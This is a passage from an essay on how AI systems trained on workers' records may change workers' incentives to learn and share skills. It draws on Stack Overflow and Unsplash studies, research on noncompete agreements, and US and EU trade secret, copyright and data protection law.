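| Basic | 33 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Intermediate | 53 per cent | 35 per cent |
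| Advanced | About 15 per cent | 54 per cent |

The loss of easy questions was concentrated in common subjects, where AI had plenty of training data. There was no similar shift between 2019 and 2022. This pattern is what one would expect if programmers now take simple problems to a chatbot and post only the problems it cannot solve.

These figures are shares, so they do not show that people ask more hard questions than before. If the total number of questions fell by 72 per cent over the period, the number of advanced ones would be unchanged. Difficulty is also different from quality. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that readers' votes on posts stayed the same after ChatGPT appeared, so the site was losing well-liked posts along with poor ones in the first months after the release.

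Some experts may still have refused to answer. We cannot detect this from question counts, and the researchers did not ask contributors about their motives. But refusal does not easily explain a decline concentrated in easy questions on common subjects, because an expert who wanted to keep valuable knowledge from AI would hold back answers to rare and difficult problems.

Lower demand can still reduce learning. Beginners who answered easy questions practised explaining and had their mistakes corrected, and they now have fewer chances to do so. Exchanges that used to be public also now take place in private chats with an AI system, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that only the company running the system can learn from them. A programmer who tells a chatbot that its answer failed, and how she fixed the problem, gives the correction to that company and not to other programmers.

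### Photographers on Unsplash

Unsplash, a free stock photo website, provides a comparison that the customer-support studies lack. In August 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 photographs that anyone could use commercially, including to train AI. It told contributors through its blog and newsletter. It did not pay them, and they could opt out only by deleting their photographs or accounts.

*AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) uses the way Unsplash chose photographs for its dataset. A computer query selected nature photographs that the site's editors had already picked for quality. It stopped at 25,000 without sorting them in any meaningful order, so whether an eligible photograph was included was close to chance. The paper compares 8,298 contributors with at least one photograph in the dataset with 3,754 who had eligible photographs but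 none in the dataset. Both groups faced the same demand for stock photographs and the same competition from AI, so lower demand cannot explain a difference between them.

Contributors with photographs in the dataset uploaded about 1.1 fewer a month than the comparison group, a fall of nearly 40 per cent from their earlier average of 2.9.

| Contributors with photographs in the dataset | Fall in monthly uploads |
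|---|---|
| One photograph included | 22 per cent |
| Several photographs included | 45 per cent |
| Everyone, up to August 2022 | 34 per cent |
| Everyone, after August 2022 | 49 per cent |

The fall was larger after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion, the first image generator that people could run on their own computers, appeared. This suggests that contributors reacted more strongly once they could see what AI could do with photographs. People who advertised that they were available for hire cut their uploads by 1.6 a month, compared with 0.7 for others, although those available for hire may have uploaded more to begin with. Contributors also became much less likely to upload photographs that the editors picked out for quality, which is consistent with keeping their best work for somewhere else.

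Contributors mostly stopped adding new work but left their old work up, and far fewer left altogether. By May 2023, about 4.5 per cent of the affected accounts had disappeared, compared with 3.8 per cent of the comparison group. Photographs in the dataset were less likely to disappear than similar ones outside it (7 per cent against 9).

One weakness of the design is that affected contributors were already more active before the release, uploading about three photographs a month while the others uploaded 1.3. If everyone's activity had halved for some unrelated reason, the gap between the groups would have shrunk by almost one photograph a month, which is most of the estimated effect. Several findings count against that explanation. The gap had been steady for 18 months and began to shrink immediately after the release. The result was similar when the researchers gave less weight to people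 who had uploaded a lot. They also tracked 1,084 contributors who posted on Instagram as well. Their activity there did not change significantly, and the comparison group's uploads followed the same course on both sites.

The Instagram data also help distinguish effects on sharing from effects on learning. Affected photographers kept posting pictures elsewhere, so they had not given up photography. The data do not show whether they put less effort into improving. Fewer newcomers might also take up photography if they expect AI to copy their work.

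Contributors reacted much more strongly than the economic models would predict. Holding back new work could not remove the pictures Unsplash had already released, and one photographer's pictures make almost no difference to an image generator's quality. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* notes that nobody asked the photographers why they uploaded less. The pattern would fit better if they resented the unpaid use, or wanted to earn money from their work elsewhere, than if they were trying to weaken the AI. Affected photographers were three times as likely as others to join Unsplash+, a programme that pays contributors and forbids the use of their pictures for AI training.

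Contributors also lost almost nothing by refusing. Unsplash did not pay for ordinary uploads, so even a mildly annoyed contributor could easily stop, whereas a support agent who stopped answering customers would lose her job. The fall of nearly 40 per cent is therefore better evidence of how people behave when they can withdraw freely than of what an employer should expect from its staff. The closest workplace equivalents are voluntary acts, such as writing a guide for colleagues or building an agent skill file.

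On some other sites the two motives are hard to tell apart. Peukert and colleagues cite a study by Lin (2024) of the art site DeviantArt, where artists published 22 per cent less after the site added a tool that generates pictures. They may have published less because they objected to AI learning from art like theirs, or because they had to compete for viewers with large numbers of generated pictures.

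The loss of new photographs also leaves less material for training AI. Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing Unsplash's whole catalogue for commercial training would have cut the flow of new photographs by 39 per cent over about three years. This assumes that every contributor would have reacted as the affected ones did, though some might have minded less if nobody had been singled out. According to Esade, the actual release affected only about 4 per cent of contributors, but it reduced the variety of new photographs by around 4 per cent over three years and increased repetition by 2.5 per cent.

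### Enrolment and apprenticeships

The number of students who choose to study computing is a broader sign of investment in skill. Han and colleagues note that generative AI is changing job opportunities in software engineering and shifting students' interest in computer science.

If students turn away from the subject because they expect fewer jobs, they are reacting to a lower return on the skill, but that does not show that capture by employers lowered it. AI that needs no data from workers, another of the three causes of lower learning in the earlier models, is at least as plausible here, because it would give students the same reason to choose another subject even if no employer had ever recorded a programmer's work.

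By contrast, *Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training* (Mühlemann, 2025) found that sustained use of AI was associated with 14 per cent more new apprenticeships among German workplaces that trained apprentices between 2019 and 2023. AI use was not linked to whether a workplace trained apprentices at all. Most of that period came before generative AI was common, and the figures count filled places, which depend on how many trainees firms wanted and how many young people wanted to learn. The figures also do not separate firms that trained AI on their workers' records from firms that did not.

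### What deployed systems still need from staff

The value of being skilled depends on how much an employer can do without skilled people. The early customer-support assistant still left much of the work to them. Even when the software was working normally, 30 to 40 per cent of chats got no suggestion, and agents followed only 38 per cent of the suggestions they got. The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, for which it had enough examples but which any one agent had seldom met. It saved less on the rarest problems, for which it had few examples. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have dealt with the same number of problems in 12 per cent fewer hours, so it would still have needed most of its agents. At Taobao in 2024, agents used a suggestion in about a fifth of chats. Customers came back just as often, and Ni and colleagues give as a likely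 reason that the assistant did not change what agents were authorised to offer.

Those systems are old, and newer models can do far more. Testing AI on tasks that an organisation's staff actually do is a better guide to the present. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes such a test at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. A staff member picked three tasks that people there had done and that required long-range planning, creativity and taste, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI agents to do it unaided.

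The staff member acknowledged that more effort could have improved the AI's performance. The exercise therefore probably understates what a company could get from AI after months of adapting it to one job. The tasks were also likely to be hard for current AI, which makes them a poor guide to a support centre, where many problems recur.

An employer could run the same kind of test twice, once with a general model and once with a model trained on its own staff's records. The difference in results would show how much the staff's know-how still adds to what the general model can do.

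A company may need only a few experts even when its AI system cannot do the whole job. In the earlier example of ten posts served by one copy, a single skilled person was enough to keep the copy up to date. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres already ask their best agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. These agents have to be better than the assistant, so a company that relies on them still has a reason to train some newcomers beyond the level they can reach with the assistant.

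## Evidence from noncompete agreements

No field study has yet followed newcomers for long enough to show whether they learn less when their employer can copy what they know. Since the 2000s, however, economists have studied noncompete agreements, which also move part of the return on a skill from the worker to her employer, by stopping her from selling the skill to a rival. These studies show how much workers and employers then invest in skill, and they are the closest thing to a test of how capture might affect learning. They provide much less evidence about sharing, because a worker under a noncompete has no particular reason to hide what she knows.

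Becker predicted that firms would not pay for general skills because rivals would bid wages up to the skills' full value, but a noncompete stops those rivals from hiring the worker. Gopal, Li and Rawling (2026), in *Do Non-Compete Agreements Help or Hurt Workers?*, point out that it usually blocks moves only within an industry, so a skill that is useful across that industry becomes in effect firm-specific. The worker in the earlier example earns the whole 100 from a general skill because rivals can bid for her. Under a noncompete, she and her employer get 50 each, so she will still learn the skill if it costs her 30 but not if it costs her 60. Her employer now has a reason to pay for training. The theory therefore predicts that employers invest more and workers invest less.

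Researchers seldom know who has signed a noncompete, so most of them study the law instead. US states decide whether courts will enforce these agreements. According to IZA World of Labor's *Noncompete agreements in employment contracts*, California and North Dakota do not allow enforcement, while Florida allows it in a broad set of cases. These states also differ in many other ways, so the better studies follow states that change their rules. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2023) compiles the changes in every state from 1991 to 2014. Ninety per cent of them came from court rulings, which are less likely than new statutes to be a response to the local economy.

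*Noncompetes and the spread of ideas* (Smith, 2026) describes one such ruling. Until 2004, an Ohio employer who wanted an existing employee to sign a noncompete had to give her something in return, such as a raise. The state's Supreme Court then ruled that letting her keep her job was enough.

### Whether workers lose the return

Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz found that raising the enforceability of noncompetes from the 25th to the 75th percentile of states lowers average earnings by about 2 per cent. The loss is larger in occupations where noncompetes are common. They estimate by extrapolation that making the agreements unenforceable nationwide would raise average earnings by between 3.5 and 13.7 per cent. This estimate is much less certain than the 2 per cent, because such a change would go well beyond the law changes they observed.

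The study also tested why stricter enforcement of noncompetes lowers earnings. In states with lenient enforcement, a worker's pay reflects the best job market since she was hired, because good times bring outside offers that she can use to get a raise or a better job. In strict states, her pay reflects conditions when she was hired. Noncompetes therefore reduce pay by worsening the worker's alternatives to her job, whereas capturing her judgement in AI improves the employer's alternatives to her.

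Stricter enforcement of noncompetes also lowers the earnings of workers who haven't signed one. Where a local labour market crosses a state border, stricter enforcement in one state lowers earnings on the other side too, probably because fewer jobs open up when fewer people change jobs.

Oregon banned noncompetes for hourly-paid workers in 2008. Lipsitz and Starr (2022), in *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that hourly wages then rose by 2 to 3 per cent on average. If about one hourly worker in seven had signed a noncompete, and only they gained, their wages must have risen by 14 to 21 per cent. Their true gain was probably smaller, since other workers probably benefited too. Workers also changed jobs more often, and average occupational status improved. An Austrian ban for low-wage workers had only limited effects on earnings, according to a 2021 study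 by Young that Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz cite.

Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, ran an experiment instead of relying on changes in the law. With two competing finance firms, they made about 14,000 offers to freelance recruiters for a short résumé-screening job. Some contracts had no noncompete, some had one on page seven, and some displayed it prominently. Every contract included a nondisclosure agreement, which bars workers from passing on confidential information. The rival firm later offered the recruiters work and a chance to reveal the first firm's secrets.

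Removing the noncompete increased moves to the rival firm by 36 to 52 per cent and workers' total earnings from the two firms by 12 to 17 per cent. It did not increase leaks of secrets.

The recruiters who accepted a job with a noncompete were not paid more for it, and many did not know it was there. Half of those who opened a contract with the clause on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. The clause had no detectable effect on job moves until the firm reminded departing workers of it. A clause that workers overlook cannot discourage them from learning a skill, though it can still reduce their return on that skill later. The same probably applies to a contract clause that lets an employer train AI on its workers' records.

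Studies of people who sign noncompetes are more favourable to the agreements. Gopal and colleagues followed a national sample of Americans who were in their thirties in 2017. They compared people who signed their first noncompete on taking a new job with people who changed jobs and never signed one. Signers' wages rose by about 10 per cent at once, and they stayed in their jobs 6 per cent longer. After six years the wage gain had shrunk to 5 per cent. *The Impact of Noncompetes on Wages and Job Tenure* (Potter, Kurmann and Hobijn, 2026) used the same survey and found slower wage growth among signers with little education but faster growth among highly educated ones.

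These results are compatible with the losses from stricter laws. A firm may pay well for jobs where it asks for a noncompete, while the spread of noncompetes reduces the offers everyone else receives. Firms that use noncompetes may also be better employers in ways the survey did not record, since it had little information about firms. Gopal and colleagues found no sign that signers' wages were rising faster before they signed, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

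### Whether employers train more

*Consider This* (Starr 2019) is the main study of how noncompetes affect training. In a large US household survey, average enforcement of noncompetes is associated with 14 per cent more training than no enforcement, and most of that training was paid for by the firm and intended to upgrade or teach skills. Hourly wages were 4 per cent lower and rose less with time in the job, so workers got more training but a smaller share of what it produced.

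An earlier draft, Starr (2015), compares occupations that often appear in noncompete lawsuits with occupations that rarely do, to test whether the gap in training is wider in states that enforce noncompetes strictly. About 23 per cent of workers in the often-litigated occupations had received firm-sponsored training in the past year. The draft estimates that giving California Florida's noncompete laws would raise that share by at least 13.7 per cent, or about three percentage points. Because the draft compares states in a single period, the estimate could also reflect other differences between states that matter more for some occupations than for others.

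In some states, a noncompete is binding only if the employer gives extra pay, training or a promotion in return for the worker's signature. Starr's draft also found that training and wages were both higher in those states than in states where continued employment was enough. Starr's explanation is that these laws secure benefits for workers who don't bargain for themselves. In a survey cited in the draft, only 10 per cent of workers had negotiated over their noncompete and only 30 per cent had another job offer when asked to sign.

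Evidence from Japan is similar to the US evidence. Kodama, Kambayashi and Izumi (2025), in *Non-compete Agreements*, found that firms that use noncompetes are more likely to train their workers, particularly off the job, and have higher average wages and productivity. But firms that already plan to spend heavily on training have the most reason to ask for noncompetes, so the training plans may have led to the agreements.

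Gopal and colleagues found no increase in formal training among signers and no shift towards more sophisticated tasks. They attribute the higher wages to informal training or learning on the job, which the survey did not measure. This may be right, since people learn much of what they know about their work outside formal courses, but their only evidence of extra learning is the wage gain itself.

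*The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) uses LinkedIn profiles to show that stricter enforcement of noncompetes reduced employee departures in knowledge-intensive occupations. Established firms that depended on those occupations invested more in physical capital, while fewer new firms entered the same sectors. According to Chicago Booth, the estimated extra investment in an earlier version of the paper was $6,000 for every $100,000 of a company's net capital, and $10,000 for companies with many skilled employees.

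Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found the opposite pattern among publicly traded firms. Intangible investment, which includes research, rose, while physical investment did not change. Both results suggest that firms spend more when their workers are less likely to leave, but because the results differ on what firms buy, it is hard to know how much of the extra money goes into skill.

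In Singh and colleagues' model, workers' freedom to leave can lead a firm to invest more in their skills. Starr's results suggest that it usually does not increase formal training.

### Whether workers invest less in themselves

*Ties that Truly Bind* (Garmaise, 2011) is the usual source for the claim that noncompetes discourage workers from improving their own skills. It covers executives at large US companies, 70 per cent of which used noncompetes with their top managers. Its evidence comes from differences between states and from law changes in Texas, Florida and Louisiana. Stricter enforcement reduced executives' moves between firms, lowered their pay, shifted it towards salary, and reduced capital spending per employee.

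Garmaise inferred the effect on learning, without observing it directly, from a model in which both the firm and the manager can invest in the manager's skill. If noncompetes only made firms invest more, managers should become more productive. Lower pay and lower capital spending fit better if noncompetes also make managers invest less in themselves, and if managers' investment matters more than the firm's. Garmaise concludes that the drop in managers' investment outweighs the firm's extra investment.

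Each step of this inference is open to doubt. Pay could fall because managers can no longer use outside offers to bargain, even if they learn as much as before. A 2021 study by Kini and colleagues, which used a broader set of law changes, found that executives' pay rose with stricter enforcement, according to Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz. Jeffers found more capital spending, while Garmaise found less.

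Starr tested this more directly and found no link between noncompete enforceability and training that workers pay for themselves. This is evidence against a large effect, but only on formal training. A manager who expects to stay in her job may stop reading about her field or volunteering for hard projects, and a survey question about training would not capture that.

*Worker Heterogeneity and the Effect of Non-Competes on Firm Performance* (He and Wintoki, 2026) finds that when states weakened enforcement of noncompete agreements, firms in industries that rely on knowledge workers raised their return on assets by 1.4 percentage points relative to other firms, which is 22 per cent of the average. Returns may have risen because workers built more skill once it paid them more, or because the best workers moved to the best firms. The gains were concentrated in the most productive knowledge-intensive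 firms, and productive inventors moved towards productive firms. If workers in general had invested more in their skills, the gains should have spread across all the knowledge-intensive firms. He and Wintoki think both mechanisms probably operate, but their data mainly support the movement of talent. They note that gains in skill build up slowly inside individuals and do not appear in company records.

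Patents are a rough measure of the combined result. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei found that an average-sized increase in the enforceability of noncompetes reduced a state's patents by 16 to 18 per cent, weighted by citations from later patents. The fall lasted at least ten years and was as large among the best patents as among the rest. Patenting also fell within the publicly traded firms that had increased their intangible investment. Kate Reinmuth and Emma Rockall, the economists Smith interviewed, studied 26 law changes and found a fall of about 14 per cent after five years.

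Employers' extra investment therefore does not make up for the other ways noncompetes reduce innovation. Much of the loss seems to come from ideas moving less between firms rather than from inventors making less effort. Technology fields where inventors' moves fell most also lost the most patents, and the effect was twice as large for patents that built on other firms' knowledge. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei mention that workers may also have less incentive to discover things, but their tests do not isolate this cause.

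In *Optimal Regulation of Noncompete Contracts*, Shi (2023) models noncompetes as making firms invest more in workers' general skills, but also finds that firms use them to demand too large a payment from a worker's next employer. When Shi applies the model to managers, the best policy is close to a ban.

Current evidence suggests that employers provide modestly more training, and workers earn modestly less, where noncompetes are strictly enforced. It is plausible that workers also invest less in their own skills, but this rests mostly on Garmaise's inference. Nobody has measured the two kinds of investment on the same scale, so it is unclear whether one is larger.

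### How a copy differs from a noncompete

Employers with noncompetes train more because they expect trained workers to stay. Whether they stay matters less if the employer has an AI copy of their skill. In the earlier example, a skill costs 30 to learn and is worth 100 to any employer. Suppose that a copy, made while a trained worker is in the job, provides 60 of that value. Suppose also that the noncompete lasts as long as the skill does, that rivals do not have the copy, and that the worker and her employer split evenly any value rivals cannot bid for.

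| | Worker's return on the skill | Employer's return on the first worker it trains | Employer's return on the next worker it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Noncompete only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Copy only | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 80 | 20 |

An employer that relies only on a noncompete trains every new recruit, because it gains more from each worker than the training costs. An employer that can copy workers' judgement into AI but has no noncompete will pay to train one person, even if it knows she will leave for a rival offering 100, because it keeps the copy. It then has no reason to pay to train anyone else until the copy needs updating. A study covering only a firm's first year with capture might therefore find more training, much as Starr did with noncompetes, and miss a later fall.

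An AI copy of a worker's judgement restricts her less than a noncompete in other respects. Cowgill and colleagues note that enforcing a noncompete keeps all of a worker's skills from competitors, including those unrelated to the firm's secrets. A copy captures only what the records contain, and the worker can still use the same skills elsewhere. Ideas also still move between firms when people do, so the fall in patenting is a poor guide to the effect of capture alone.

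Noncompetes often expire one or two years after a worker leaves. An AI copy of her judgement has no end date, although it loses value as products and customers change.

One study connects noncompetes with AI directly. *How does worker mobility affect business adoption of a new technology?* (Chen, Balasubramanian and Forman, 2024) uses data on more than 153,000 US business establishments from 2010 and 2018. After law changes made it easier for workers to move, establishments became significantly less likely to adopt machine learning, even though losing workers more easily could have given firms a reason to turn to machines. A likely reason is that early machine learning needed skilled staff, and firms were reluctant to build a system around people who might leave. The data predate generative AI, and most of the systems probably did not copy workers' judgement. The relationship could reverse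 where a system needs little expert help once it is running.

### Workers who face both

The last row of the table describes a worker whose judgement the employer has copied and whom a noncompete bars from moving. Either arrangement alone leaves her with at least 50, so she learns at a cost of 30, but together they leave her with only 20, so she does not. The employer will still pay to train the first worker, because it keeps 80. It gets only 20 from the next one, so neither side will pay the full 30, even though a trained worker would add 40 to what the copy produces. They could each pay 15 for a course, but the cost of practice and study that the worker does on her own is much harder to split.

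This probably overstates the problem for skills that last a long time. Suppose a skill earns 10 a year for ten years. A worker with a one-year noncompete could sit out the year and still earn 90 from a rival, so she would still learn it. If the skill earned 50 a year for only two years, sitting out a year would leave her only 50. So two arrangements that look mild separately do the most damage together when skills go out of date quickly, or when the worker cannot afford a year without using them. She may also have options outside the industry, since nearly two-thirds of job changes in Gopal and colleagues' sample were between industries.

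Noncompetes could also lead workers to hide their know-how from the AI again. In the three-worker example, an outside offer of 70 removed a worker's reason to do this, and a noncompete that kept her from taking the offer would restore that reason.

Employers may value noncompetes more once AI can copy workers' judgement. If a trained worker joins a rival, the rival can make its own copy, which would permanently end the first employer's advantage over that rival. Before AI, the rival gained only the output of one more skilled person.

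### The law in December 2026

The number of workers who face both arrangements depends partly on the law, and the US has no national rule on noncompetes. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a rule that would have banned almost all of them. A federal court in Texas blocked the rule nationwide on 20 August 2024, two weeks before it was due to take effect. According to the FTC, the commission voted 3–1 on 5 September 2025 to drop its appeals, and it removed the rule from the federal code on 12 February 2026. District courts had found that the rule exceeded the agency's powers and was arbitrary, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

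The FTC can still challenge individual noncompetes as unfair. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Five Takeaways From the FTC's Decision to Abandon the Noncompete Rule* describes warning letters the agency sent to large healthcare employers and staffing firms within days of dropping its appeals.

Two bills in Congress would restrict noncompetes. On 1 September 2026, Representatives Scott Peters and Tom Kean reintroduced the Workforce Mobility Act, which Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026) describes as limiting them to certain cases. On 22 October, Representative Ro Khanna introduced a narrower bill for workers below set income thresholds. EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026) cites a report that the cutoff would be $100,000 a year. Oregon's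 experience suggests that a ban like Khanna's would raise pay, but it would not cover many of the experts whose judgement is most worth copying.

Mathewes (2026) reports in *Why physician noncompetes are under fire* that fourteen states have limited noncompetes for healthcare professionals since 2024. Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey wants to restrict them more widely, a proposal that has split the state's businesses (WBUR, *Fight over non-competes pits Mass. businesses against each other*, 2026). On 5 November 2026, a Colorado appeals court ruled that the state's penalties for unlawful noncompetes, which took effect in 2022, also apply to agreements signed before then. Florida, however, passed a law in 2025 that lets employers hold some higher-paid workers to noncompetes of up to four years.

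Abroad, Austria bans noncompetes for low-wage workers, and Cowgill and colleagues list the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy and Australia among the countries debating reform.

Changing the law may not be enough to change what workers do. American Compass (2026), a think tank that favours a national ban, notes that employees are often unaware of their rights even where noncompetes have no legal force. In the experiment with recruiters, noncompetes reduced moves to the rival even in states that do not enforce them. A Californian whose employer has copied her skill is free to sell it to a competitor, but a clause in her contract and a reminder on her last day might make her think she isn't. Even without a noncompete, an employer in some states may be able to block a worker's move if it convinces a court that the worker would inevitably disclose its trade secrets in the new job.

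## Trade secret law and who owns what a worker knows

A worker who never signed a noncompete can join a rival, but she cannot take her employer's trade secrets with her. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute from 1979, a trade secret can be a formula, a technique or a way of doing a job. It must have economic value because outsiders do not generally know it, and its holder must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. By 2013, 47 states had adopted the act (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018, *Trade secrets and innovation*). Since 2016, employers have also been able to sue under a federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act. These statutes and the court rulings on them are the closest thing the United States has to a rule dividing what a worker knows between her and her employer.

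### Skill and secrets

Hrdy (2019) writes in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* that courts in all fifty states hold that an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience cannot be her employer's trade secret. This covers general skills she learned on the job as well as those she already had. A loan analyst who learned to spot doctored accounts while working for one lender can use that ability at another, but she cannot take the first lender's list of customers whose loans are about to expire.

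General skill has a narrower meaning in law than in Becker's economics, where even a secret pricing method counts as general if rivals would value it as much as the worker's employer does. Becker thought people automatically have a property right in their skills, but trade secrets are an exception, because a worker who knows one needs her former employer's permission to use it.

Before the Civil War, American courts presumed that workers owned their ideas unless a contract said otherwise, and the employer's property was limited to physical things such as laboratory notebooks. Contigiani and colleagues, drawing on the legal historian Catherine Fisk, say that between 1890 and 1920 courts began to treat employees' know-how as something a firm could own. In 1911 a New York court still refused to make a man who changed employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory". Courts also used to protect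 written secrets but not memorised ones, according to FindLaw's *The Cutting Edge of Trade Secret Law*. They now protect both, so they have to separate memorised secrets from skill.

*Electro-Craft v. Controlled Motion*, decided by the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1983, is a leading case on the conflict between an employer's right to protect real secrets and an employee's right to compete using what she has learned. The court recognised both rights. Hall, a Minnesota lawyer, explains in *Who Owns AI Skill Files* that it then reversed a judgment for the employer because, although the employer's information had value, the employer had not shown reasonable efforts to keep it secret. An employer can therefore lose because of careless security, whatever the court thinks about the employee's skill.

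California courts lean further towards the employee. In *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), Apple had hired people from a smaller company, Hooked Media, which then sued. The appeals court held that suing a former employee for using her own knowledge would amount to "retroactively imposing on the employee a covenant not to compete". The law firm Beck Reed Riden expects the ruling to help OpenAI, which Apple is now suing over former Apple staff (*The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*).

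Hrdy argues that many courts misapply the exclusion. They check only whether people outside the company know the information or whether the employee knew it before she took the job. They overlook know-how that is secret to one company but that the employee needs to keep working in her profession, and which she should be free to use.

### What recording changes

Suppose the loan analyst has noticed that applicants who send their accounts unusually early tend to be hiding something. While she keeps this insight to herself, her employer would find it hard to claim as a trade secret, because it may not know the insight exists and has done nothing to keep it secret. If the lender trains a model on her decisions and restricts access to the model, it can test how much the insight is worth and show who was allowed to see the model.

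Recording a general skill does not turn it into a trade secret. But a court that took the shortcut Hrdy describes would find that outsiders do not know the habit and that the analyst did not know it when she was hired, and could easily conclude that it belongs to the lender. Capturing a skill therefore strengthens an employer's claim on the points that courts check most often.

A model can also be a poor source of evidence. Beck Reed Riden's *Who Owns an AI-Generated Trade Secret?* (April 2026) concludes that a company can own a secret it does not know about but cannot sue over one it cannot describe. A habit that exists only in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may be as hard for the company to put into words as it was for the analyst. Written procedures and skill files are much easier to describe to a judge.

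The lender can benefit from the model without suing anybody, though. The general-skill exclusion limits what a firm can stop a former employee from doing, but not the firm's own use of a copy. A worker could try to claim her method as her own trade secret, but she would have to show that she took steps to keep it secret, which an agent on a recorded line can hardly do. Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, call this an ownership gap. They argue that people do not hand over their judgement when they exchange labour for pay, and that it is often hard to tell whether a skill came from the organisation's training or the person's own development.

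Copying a worker's know-how affects her reason to learn very differently from barring her from using it elsewhere. In the earlier example, a worker still earned the full 100 from a general skill after her employer copied 60 of it. If a court decides that the copied part is the employer's secret and bars her from using it elsewhere, rivals will bid only 40, so she will not learn the skill if it costs her 50. Her employer gains 60 from the copy with or without the ruling, and the ruling's only further benefit to the employer is that rivals cannot use the copied part.

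### Copyright and contract

Copyright gives employers a stronger starting position. Under the American rule on "works made for hire", the employer owns the copyright in anything an employee writes within the scope of her job, unless the two agree otherwise in a signed document. As Hall points out, a skill file she writes for the company's AI agents belongs to the company from the start. A contractor, however, may own the files she writes for a client who does not get a written assignment.

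But copyright covers wording and arrangement, and the statute excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation". A skill file is mostly procedure, so Hall considers its copyright thin, especially if the file is short. Another lender could describe the same steps in different words without infringing. Trade secret law protects the steps themselves, so it matters more for know-how.

Employers can close most of the remaining gaps by contract. The law firm Akerman advises them to define confidential information broadly enough to include prompts, AI outputs, summaries and embeddings (numerical representations of text that AI systems use to search it). It also suggests asking people who leave to certify that they have not exported an AI tool's memory of their work. This advice shows how far a careful company could go, but not how many have done so. Such a term is also as easy to miss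 as the recruiters' noncompete clause.

Ajunwa (2025), in *AI and Captured Capital*, argues that default rules give firms the property rights in data collected from workers, and that workers should own this data because it creates value. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains "captured capital" as the coercive collection and use of workers' data to improve algorithms that may eventually replace them.

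Ajunwa's description of the default rules holds up well, at least in the United States, but the argument for ownership is harder to defend. The value of a support transcript also comes from the customer, the product and the hundreds of other agents whose chats taught the model what was unusual about this one. If creating value were enough to establish ownership, all these contributors would have a claim. The argument works better for the recorded judgement of a few identifiable experts, where one can tell whose work made the difference.

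### Data protection in the United States and the European Union

Data protection law could limit capture earlier, when the employer collects the records. According to *Data Rights for Workers* (Kim and Leavitt, 2026), nearly all recently enacted or proposed American data protection laws leave out workers. California's consumer privacy law, which has covered employees since 2023, is the main exception. A Californian bill, AB 2027, would go further and bar employers from using workers' personal information to build certain AI systems. It had passed one Assembly committee by May 2026, when the website Shadow AI Watch (2026) wrote that it would be the first American law of its kind.

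The European Union has stricter rules on both secrets and data. Its 2016 directive on trade secrets defines them much as American law does, but it also explicitly excludes general skills, which American statutes do not. Employers cannot use the directive to limit an employee's use of experience and skills she acquired honestly in the normal course of her job.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to workers as well as consumers. An employer needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data, so a company that recorded calls to check quality can't assume that it may also train a model on them. Consent is usually a weak basis, because regulators doubt that an employee can freely refuse her employer. She can ask for a copy of her data and object to some uses. In Germany, elected works councils also have a say over systems that can monitor staff.

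These rights apply to personal data, not know-how. Qian and Yu note that the GDPR and its Chinese counterpart govern personal data, that intellectual property law covers authored works, and that tacit knowledge falls outside both. A recording of an agent calming an angry customer is about the agent, but a model that has learned this skill from thousands of recordings may contain nothing that identifies her, which would leave her little to object to.

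In *Data Laws at Work*, Dubal criticises the European approach more broadly. She argues that rights to information and consent suit independent consumers who can go elsewhere, whereas the law places workers under their employer's direction. Kim and Leavitt similarly criticise simply extending American consumer rules to workers, and propose recognising workers' collective interest in data. They are mainly concerned with algorithmic management, which uses data to schedule, rate and discipline staff. As The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2026) summarises the argument, a system built for the whole workforce affects everybody, so each person's data does too.

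The argument is at least as strong for capture, because an individual right to object would not help a worker whose colleagues can teach the AI the same things, as in the three-worker example.

Europe also differs in copyright. *Bridging the Workers' Data Value Gap in the Age of Corporate Automation* compares the EU, Britain and the United States and finds that the law largely fails to protect workers whose employers use their data, with one important exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The directive's protections include a right to appropriate and proportionate pay for authors who license or transfer their rights. This right excludes authors of computer programs, so it might cover the prose in a skill file but not any program attached to it.

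### Research spending under stronger secrecy law

Stronger secrecy law, like noncompetes, should give employers more reason to invest and workers less. Png's *Law and Innovation* (2017) tested the effect on employers. It built an index of how well each state protected trade secrets and measured how research and development (R&D) spending by American businesses changed as states enacted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act between 1979 and 1998.

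R&D rose among larger companies and those in high-technology industries. For the average company, the act was associated with 3.2 per cent more R&D in pharmaceuticals and 3.1 per cent more in computers and office equipment, with no significant change in soaps and cleaners or in industrial machinery. These are modest gains in firms' spending and do not show whether employees learned more.

### Inevitable disclosure and inventors' incentives

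The second half of the prediction is harder to test. The best evidence comes from the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which some courts stop a worker from taking a new job even if the worker never signed a noncompete. Dogan and Slater (2023) write that courts apply the doctrine most often to senior executives and others who know time-sensitive competitive information.

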